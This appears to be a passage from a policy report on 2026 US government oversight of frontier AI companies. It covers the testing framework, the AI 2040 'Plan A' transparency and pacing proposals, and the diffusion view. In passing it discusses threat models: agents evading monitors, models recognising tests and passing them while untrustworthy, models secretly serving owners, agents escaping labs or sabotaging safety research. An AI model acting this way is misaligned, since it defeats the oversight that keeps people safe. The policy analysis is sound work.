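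That directive affected work inside the company because it took the models away from some staff. But it did not stop American employees from using them for research or require Anthropic to tell officials what that research was. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request, as FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recounts. That request concerned only the model's release.

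On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI of all kinds. The accord's commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe them as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

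On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Reuters gives 31 January as the date for the minimum standards. An internal safety team could examine a model that never leaves the company, but those standards will determine whether it has to. The findings would go first to the company's managers, directors and auditors, so officials would learn little unless the standards also required someone to tell them.

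| Federal action in 2026 | What it offers officials | Does it reach a model used only internally? |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Early access to models with strong hacking skills | Only if the company volunteers the model; the 30-day period depends on a planned release |
| June export controls | Power to cut off foreign users | Partly; the ban covered foreign employees but not American ones |
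| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Influence over who gets a model first | No |
| September accord and its deadlines | Assurance from safety teams, auditors and boards | Depends on the minimum standards due in January |

### How insight could become control

Critics of government access fear that officials who can see inside a company will start to control it. Officials with this access would know when each company planned to release its next model and where its safeguards were weak. Suppose two companies have equally weak safeguards, and officials restrict only the one whose chief executive has criticised the president. The officials could truthfully say they had found a security problem. If the evidence about both companies was secret, nobody outside could tell that the other company had the same problem.

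Writing for the nonprofit Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is already choosing which companies can release models and which customers get them. He says the administration has a history of playing companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how it could use their technology. He supports rigorous testing but does not trust this administration to do it in secret.

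Winter and Bullock want government to have more capacity, but they share some of this worry. They write that in its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They say its aim was to punish the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. They add that a government might need to do exactly the same things in a real emergency. This is why they did not recommend expanding emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act.

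The June order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but that clause applies only to the order's own section on frontier models. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. After 12 June, any company that received a "voluntary" request knew what the government could do if it refused. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and FAI's commentary both conclude that the government had in effect begun licensing models.

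Other critics of the order disagree about how to fix it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it could be the basis of a workable system but should have been mandatory. A statute could address both complaints by requiring companies to give access and limiting what officials may do with it, whereas a voluntary programme backed by an unstated threat does neither.

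Supporters of government insight can point out that officials needed no special access to take control in June. They used existing powers against models already on sale. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency. If officials had tested the two models a month earlier, they might plausibly have asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards and never disabled anything. But early access did not keep officials out of commercial decisions. They were soon telling companies which customers could use a model before its release.

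### The undisclosed testing framework

The public knows about those messages only because Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for records of the voluntary framework. The government released 132 pages that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of another 30 records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

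The government had to list the 30 records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft of the June order, the only record the government cites on its legal authority for the programme. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model early. The first message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving customers before they had finished writing the framework.

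Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The government says the lists of partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, and a published hacking test would help a company train its model to look weak. It is harder to see why the basic rules should be secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has seen it. Publishing these details, along with how long a review takes and how a company can appeal, would help an attacker very little. The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that no part can be released separately. By early November no court seemed to have ruled on these claims.

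The case suggests a risk in keeping reports on automated research confidential. The same grounds for secrecy would apply to a report that a company's AI had begun to speed up its own development. Officials might then know about an intelligence explosion while the public knew only that a reporting programme existed.

### Would dividing the oversight help?

The usual answer to the danger of misuse is to prevent any single office from controlling all the information. Officials would answer to Congress and the courts, independent assessors would examine the same models, and the public would get summaries. These protections would help in different situations, and the events of 2026 show some of their limits.

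Winter and Bullock rely mainly on elected politicians, and in the United States they expect Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies. But the White House was running the testing programme in 2026, so it could hardly provide an independent check. Congress has more leverage because it would decide CAISI's budget, and it could require CAISI, as a condition of funding, to send its findings to committee leaders from both parties. Officials would then find it harder to hide or invent a dangerous result, although committee members from the president's party might prefer not to ask about the findings.

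Courts are better at making the government disclose information about a lasting programme than at stopping a sudden order. The June controls lasted 18 days, and few lawsuits finish that quickly. Two months after Protect Democracy sued, it still did not have the seven-page framework, but it had obtained a list of the withheld records, which gives the framework's date and shows when officials wrote to companies about early customers. Companies could bring stronger cases because they know what officials have asked of them, but a company that needs those officials' goodwill for its next release has a good reason not to sue.

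Independent assessors such as METR examine companies rather than officials, so they would not notice an official passing one company's plans to another. They could make selective punishment harder by publishing comparable findings about every company. If METR had done so in June, outsiders could have judged whether Anthropic's safeguards were unusually weak. However, METR tries to avoid comparing companies, partly to keep their cooperation. The auditors that companies hire under the accord will have even more reason to avoid embarrassing a client.

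Public summaries are the easiest protection to provide, but their value depends on what they include. An agency could publish how many models it examined, how many releases it asked companies to delay, for how long, and under what law. These totals would show how heavily officials used the programme, but not whether they favoured anyone. Ten delays a year might be spread evenly across companies or all fall on one. To reveal favouritism, the agency would have to name the companies, perhaps after six months, when the information would be less useful to competitors.

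All four protections would work better if the people who look inside companies were separate from the people who can punish them. IFP's plan would bring the two groups closer together by keeping CAISI in the Commerce Department, alongside BIS, and having it advise on export controls. IFP considers this an advantage because the department already has experts on chips and trade. But one of IFP's own criteria for new policies is that they should not create a regulatory system officials are likely to misuse.

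Congress could keep CAISI where it is but allow its staff to give BIS only written findings about specified dangers, with copies to the company and to both parties' committee leaders. The company could then answer the evidence against it, and Congress could see whether officials had treated similar findings alike. Preparing the findings would delay officials by hours or days, which would hardly matter for a quarterly report but could matter a great deal if a company's agents were attacking someone else's computers. The law would therefore also need an emergency exception, which officials might be tempted to overuse.

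## From seeing research to limiting it

Officials may learn that a company's AI is speeding up its own development and still have no good way to slow it down. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, asked mainly for openness. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", asks for limits as well. In its story, governments delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, Plan A is a recommendation, though it also tries to predict what would happen if governments followed it. Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

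### What the plan asks for first

The plan's near-term proposals include familiar measures such as whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. They also include two limits on what companies may do with their own models and chips.

One proposal is to limit the gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI it releases. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan but favors this limit, because it would keep insiders from having much better AI than everyone else. A company could comply by releasing its best model sooner or by waiting to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that the law let a company use a new model internally for three months before releasing it. If the model still wasn't safe enough to release by then, the company would have to stop using it, and managers might be tempted to release it anyway. The limit therefore needs an accompanying safety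 standard for releases.

The other is a limit on the share of computing power used for research. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo suggested that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. He would like AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, and he thinks they are doing the reverse.

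### The deal with China

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, explains how two countries that do not trust each other could make such a deal. They would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture. They would then locate the existing chips. Most of these sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. Finally, they would move the chips into licensed data centres that both countries could inspect.

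The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would regulate its own companies while the other checked. The monitoring equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

With the chips monitored, the two governments would jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, then use those systems to work on alignment for several years. The pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

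The plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country could destroy the other's AI chips. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown under the deal, so if it collapsed, Kokotajlo expects the race to resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. In that case, he wants the new data centres destroyed, which would return both countries roughly to where they started.

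The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### How total research transparency would work

The two governments could verify the deal by watching how each other's chips were used. Plan A would go much further and show nearly all frontier research to the public as it happened. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". The arrangement has four parts:

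1. Companies do their training and experiments in research data centres. Separate inference data centres run finished, approved models for customers.
2. Inside each research centre, a closed database holds the model weights, records of the models' internal activity, some training data and some technical settings. Nobody can read it, including the company's own researchers.
3. An open internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write down. Researchers inside the secure site can read it directly.
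4. Anyone outside can request material from the open database. Whatever leaves also goes into a public database, along with a log of what the company's researchers do with the research chips.

Members of the public could also buy computing time in a research centre and run their own experiments, including on partly trained models. The public database would exclude customers' conversations.

To protect the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about 1 megabyte a second. At that rate, copying out a model with one terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days. The limit would do little to protect a new algorithm, because a one-megabyte description of it could be copied out in a second.

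A thief with the whole connection could steal a one-terabyte model in only twelve days. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing weights over the network would take decades, but for a model that size, this would be true only if the thief got about a thousandth of the connection. Much of the protection therefore comes from the other rules, which would auction the outgoing capacity and make everything sent out public. To steal the weights quickly, a thief would have to outbid everyone else for days and disguise a terabyte of weights as ordinary research that anyone could inspect.

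Total research transparency would itself limit research, because it would remove much of the reward for racing. A company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in a form people cannot read, and if it holds back, a rival may build one. Under total transparency, rivals would see the new method at once and could copy it, so the company would gain almost nothing by making its models harder to monitor.

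Outsiders could also check whether officials were treating companies equally, since they would see the same evidence about each one. They could look for signs that a company had trained a model to secretly serve its owners, but this check would be limited. One of the plan's authors conceded in an online discussion that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AI systems could audit it fully.

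### Four levels of secrecy

The AI Futures Project compares its preferred arrangement with three others. Under filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors would work inside the research sites, and the public would get reports that both governments had approved. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would live on site and could not leave or send messages out. The third alternative is to ban large-scale AI research.

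| Option | Who can examine the research | New training runs | Rough estimate of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | Allowed | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors on site; the public sees redacted reports | Allowed | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only people confined to the site | Allowed | 14% |
| Shutdown | Inspectors check that no large-scale research is happening | Banned | None, because nobody discovers new algorithms |

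The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of better training data, much of which would stay hidden. Filtered transparency would still leak nearly half, because researchers can remember algorithms. If the estimates are right, giving up public scrutiny would prevent only another 20 percentage points of leakage. To prevent much more, governments would have to confine the researchers. The authors call the estimates very rough and say they are not security experts, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

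### Trade secrets and hidden projects

Supporters of total transparency acknowledge its drawbacks. The METR researcher who wrote the Planned Obsolescence post in its favour had struggled to get companies' permission to publish. She says total transparency would mean "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into giving up enormously valuable secrets. The United States would also lose much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system built on outside auditors instead.

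IFP's milder wish for companies to publish their AI science again has some precedent. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by IFP researchers and published on Noahpinion, cites Google's detailed 2022 findings on how computing power, data and model design affect performance. But Google chose what to publish and when, so its example is weak support for a rule that would make companies reveal everything immediately.

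Plan A accepts that its rule would reduce the incentive to invent new algorithms, and it favors that effect because an algorithm can't be taken back once it is known. It also says that the rest of the plan could work with filtered transparency. This concession is important because the companies' objection to losing their secrets then applies to only one version of the deal.

Leaked algorithms would be most dangerous in the hands of a government that had hidden some chips. At the start, the monitored data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden 1.5%, and new chips would widen the difference. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Its proposal guards against leaks mainly by having regulators slow the discovery of new algorithms, so that there are fewer to leak.

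That calculation could fail if someone found a method that made superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. One critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks this is likely and wants penalties for spreading advanced AI research. He argues that most breakthroughs, including the transformer in Google's paper, have spread because researchers gave them away. The authors reply that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another commenter asks what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method. Each could run it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other had.

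### Séb Krier's charge of central planning

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objects to the whole approach because, in his view, it would let a small elite decide which research is permissible and cap the world's computing power and robots. He thinks the plan focuses too much on the danger of powerful companies and too little on that of powerful states, which have been responsible for more of history's horrors. He argues that the plan's network taps and its power to shut down most training would help a government that wanted to repress its citizens. The monitoring would catch countries that broke the deal but was not designed to catch officials who abused it. He prefers trial and error, with precautions for a narrow set of dangers such as biological weapons.

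In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that there would be no central planner. Private companies would go on developing AI, dozens of them would catch up with the leaders, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. It also sees more room for trial and error in a ten-year slowdown than in a race lasting months. On state power, it argues that a president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls, and that the taps would let the public see what the government could see anyway.

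Several readers thought this reply treated honest disagreements as misrepresentations. One noted that using those existing powers loses a president political support and may fail in court. That seems right, and permanent equipment in every large data centre would make access much easier than a contested order does. In the same discussion, one of the authors accepted that Plan A gives governments a larger role than they have now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects governments to use it badly.

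Privacy is a more specific version of Krier's worry. According to the critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would eventually reserve the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for conversations that nobody stores, and allow a million times as much without that protection. The plan would also ban advanced open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines. Kokotajlo has since said that Plan A would still work without that ban and with far more private use. If so, governments could drop the most intrusive parts and keep the controls on research, though they might not want to.

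### Would the deal hold?

The same critic thinks the deal lacks any real procedure for settling disputes. If countries disagreed about a risky training method, they would bargain, and the outcome would depend on who had the most leverage. Each side would know that if bargaining failed, the other could wreck a growing part of its economy.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence makes this look worse. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and both sides know it, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree. A country might also destroy its rival's chips for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on AI. Kokotajlo replies that mutual visibility would improve on the present situation even without formal rules, and that he would welcome a better procedure. His reply supports sharing information, but a government would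 want to know how disputes would be settled before it agreed to make its data centres vulnerable.

Getting governments to sign would be hard too. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that American data centres have private owners who can go to court, and that treaties need the Senate's consent. He thinks China is good at building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure. The plan argues that China would welcome enforced parity with the United States because it is behind. That argument is weaker if Chinese leaders expect to catch up on their own.

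Tom Davidson, another critic, warns that the deal would pile up "dry tinder", extra chips that companies could quickly switch to research if the rules collapsed. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* discusses this concern. If a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion without the deal, ten years of building data centres could make one possible. One response is that researchers would also know more about alignment by then. Which effect matters more depends on whether the main danger is the speed of the explosion or how little researchers know about alignment when it starts. Destroying the new chips would stop companies from using them for research, but only if governments carried out the threat during a crisis.

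### Would only a halt help?

Some critics consider Plan A far too permissive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely. People could keep using today's AI. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require developers to declare runs above 10²² and get approval. California's SB 53 starts to apply at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level above which the MIRI agreement would ban training.

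The AI Futures Project considers a halt a serious proposal that might be better than its own. Its reasons for continuing slowly are mostly about how long a deal can last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties limited American and Russian weapons for decades before they expired. Chips and algorithms also improve, so after a long enough halt a small hidden laboratory might be able to do what now takes a giant data centre. A hidden stock of chips would also give its owner a larger advantage if nobody else were running powerful AI.

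These are good reasons to doubt that a halt could last fifty years, but they are much weaker against a five-year halt. Plan A itself includes a halt of about six months in 2029. People who think alignment is extremely difficult also see little value in a 2040 deadline. One commenter on the launch post proposed a compromise in which governments would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years.

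### Pacing American companies

Within three weeks of Plan A's publication, employees of frontier companies were making a related request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,000 employees had signed the letter by early August. Asking for the means to slow down is a smaller request than asking governments to slow development immediately.

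Plan A begins with an international deal, but its authors now think the United States could regulate its own companies first. They argue that this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and might steal American methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, put forward four tentative options:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, including internal ones.
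- **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, at least 70% goes to serving customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5% for everything else.
- **A delay on research use.** Companies automate research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. A model completed on 1 January could start work on its successor in October.
- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors judge each company's safety case, and the government sets the limit.

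Lifland and colleagues think the last option would be best if officials ran it well, since a company could move faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But their example of a limit is "less than 1% existential risk per month", and a company that stayed just under it for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). Few people would accept that risk from any other industry, and METR's experience suggests that nobody can yet measure it to within a percentage point. Inspectors could much more easily check when a model finished training.

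In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, worked out the computing option in more detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, which independent auditors would check. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing that improves capabilities from 66% to 20% and moves much of the difference to serving customers. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they say is probably not enough.

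A cap on the percentage of computing power used for research gets weaker as a company buys more chips. Lowering the share from 66% to 15% would cut research computing to less than a quarter of its previous level. If the company's total computing power then tripled every year (an invented rate), research computing would return to its previous level after about 16 months.

Companies would also have reason to disguise research as other work. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to around 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. The disclosures would still be useful without a cap, because outsiders could use them to check whether a company that promised to slow down had done so.

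Lifland and colleagues say the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disputes this, because no existing statute mentions shares of computing power or caps on capability. The government would probably have to rely on emergency powers, and the Supreme Court has recently read one of the main emergency laws narrowly. Export controls like those imposed in June would not be enough, since they left Anthropic's American staff free to do research. A lasting limit on research would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

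IFP proposes a conditional version. Governments and companies would agree on thresholds in advance, and companies would move computing power from capability research to wider use of AI or safer kinds of research only if AI development crossed one. This would have little downside if no acceleration came, but it is hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. If the threshold had been a doubling in the pace of progress, METR's October estimate for Anthropic would have been close to it, but so uncertain that the company and its regulator could have argued for months over whether the rule applied.

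Some members of Congress would rather ban the activity. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

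Companies already use AI to help build better AI, so a literal ban on recursive self-improvement would stop everyday work. A ban on full automation alone might take effect too late to prevent the acceleration its supporters fear. Congress would have to set a limit between the two, such as a minimum number of decisions that people must still make or a minimum age for a model before it can work on the next one.

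## Why the diffusion view calls much of this unnecessary or premature

Limits on AI research make sense only if the pace of research is itself dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it mostly isn't. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but they want governments to focus on how people use it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, bases this advice on five premises about adoption, safeguards, misalignment, uncertainty and restriction. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied a few months later, in mid-2025.

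### Large effects need adoption, and adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor base their expectation of slow adoption on earlier technologies, especially electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their factories around production lines.

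Diffusion-focused critics see a similar pattern in the early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, even when institutions are cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point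 from 2023.

The dispute over doctors' adoption of AI matters little for oversight inside companies, because the AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, and caution in hospitals will not slow that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even self-improving AI would run into obstacles that better design can't remove. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each new version could drive on real roads. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned from as few examples as people do would not need decades. That is a good answer for driving, but learning from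 fewer examples would not shorten a drug trial, in which researchers have to wait to see how patients respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if AI does achieve self-improvement, their thesis is more likely to be wrong.

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised the part of their argument that bears most directly on internal use. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. The attack on Hugging Face had happened before any customer was involved. Their original essay had placed risk mainly in deployment, which was the best reason the diffusion view offered for leaving development alone.

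Even after the revision, they still disagree with the fast-takeoff view. They take the incidents as evidence that dangerous behaviour will appear early, while agents are still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, but it compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski. The two sides therefore disagree about how much time would pass between a small warning and a large disaster.

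### Control comes from safeguards at the point of use

A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse bad requests will never be the main defence against misuse. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people better, and they work against human fraudsters too. For AI agents, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from other branches of engineering. A company can give an agent only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. In 2025, they thought that controlling AI this way, without first solving alignment, did not look particularly hard.

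The AI Futures Project agrees that such safeguards are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but objects that ordinary security assumes an adversary of limited skill and patience. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password will protect you from everyone except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and nothing will protect you from Mossad. Spy agencies know this, so besides securing their computers they check whether their own staff are loyal, and alignment is the equivalent of that check for an AI company.

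Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much more capable the agents are than the people and tools guarding them. METR's four-company assessment found early in 2026 that agents were poor at stealth, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor for now, but METR expected the balance to shift within months.

When a company uses a model for its own research, the point of use is inside the company, so anyone who favors safeguards at the point of use should want to know what the company's agents can access and whether its monitors work. Kapoor and Narayanan have moved toward this view. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

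Their remedies still differ from those of the fast-takeoff camp. They want policymakers to clarify that companies are liable for what their agents do. They would invest in research on control, in turning that research into usable tools, and in organisational changes that get companies to use them, and they would put the next dollar into control rather than alignment. They also describe standards for how companies govern themselves as "a key way to pace the frontier". This is much milder than a cap on research computing, because such standards might slow a careless company but would not limit how fast a careful one could go.

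### Catastrophic misalignment is speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if we don't know whether it is really zero and further observation could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet, so more study would not remove much of it.

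Diffusion-focused critics put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid because they think the argument for it relies on doubtful assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. An AI system has to prove itself on small tasks before people trust it with large ones, so the critics expect dangerous systems to fail along the way. They treat deliberate deception by models as an important engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

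The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so patient. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that nobody had properly tested. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it. The findings on test awareness are a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a model that recognises small tasks as tests can pass them without being trustworthy on large ones.

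The AI Futures Project also disputes the definition, since forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. The AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, which is just as uncertain. It complains that people who are very unsure whether something is safe often act as if they were certain that it is. Its main example is the beginning of March 2020, when many sensible people declined to act on COVID-19 because predictions of a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. It admits that other scares, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

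Its criticism of the definition is persuasive, but accepting the definition would not exempt companies from disclosure. If observation can settle whether a risk is real, someone has to observe, and most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies. As long as misalignment remains speculative, it makes sense to hold off on expensive restrictions but collect reports now.

### Policy should work in more than one future

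Because Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree about where AI is going, they ask governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government all meet this standard. Encouraging open models is a harder case, because it would spread power if AI is an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

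The diffusion-focused critics also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project doubts that they would apply this principle to policies against bias and discrimination, which also rest on contested beliefs. But it agrees with many of their specific recommendations and calls them "75% allies".

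The two camps disagree about measures that would help in only one possible future. The AI Futures Project thinks people should prepare even for a crisis 50 or 100 years away, and notes how often people regret not having started earlier, for example on antibiotic resistance and housing shortages. Fire insurance also helps in only one future, the one where the house burns down. People buy it because the premium is small compared with the loss and because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has comparable figures for AI. Their objection is strongest against a rule like the proposed monthly limit on existential risk.

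### Restriction is brittle, and resilience spreads the defences

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. Examples include chip export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are common knowledge and rivals can match a leading model within months. A government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them, and one discovery that made models cheaper to train could still make them ineffective.

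Diffusion-focused critics also think governments have often overreached in this way. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed the policy, and encryption now protects online banking. Software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been free to download for years. Defenders gained a great deal from it because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

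Resilience would mean, for instance, using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, paying people who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help whether an attack came from a person, a released model or an agent that had escaped from a lab. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little of this. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money, whereas a president acting alone can give orders to a few AI companies.

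The AI Futures Project finds it odd to claim that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to emergencies. It asks whether officials could more easily tighten sanctions on a terrorist group in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also warns that giving defenders powerful AI doesn't help if that AI is also misaligned.

Much of this dispute is about chips. Narayanan and Kapoor see no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium, while Plan A treats advanced chips as one. Chips will probably be a bottleneck for some years and then a weaker one. Even supporters of Plan A expect it to be fragile. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of its authors gives a covert project about a 10% chance of reaching very advanced AI undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly degrading by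 then. However, even a deal that collapsed after eight years would have provided that much extra time.

The camps also value time differently. If restriction gains only four months, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on defences that last. Someone who expects research to accelerate sharply might place a high value on even a short delay at the right moment. Resilience also can't do everything that oversight inside a company would. Good defences make a hospital safer from an escaped agent, but they won't detect agents sabotaging safety research or an executive misusing an unreleased model.

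### A test for "extraordinary" intervention

The May essay was a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had praised *AI as Normal Technology* and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. As Kapoor and Narayanan read him, he concluded that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" rules, including some that stop companies selling their products. He had not defined the word, so they did. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it has these features:

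- **It is precautionary.** It restricts people because of harm that somebody anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated the harm, and especially when a less restrictive remedy exists.
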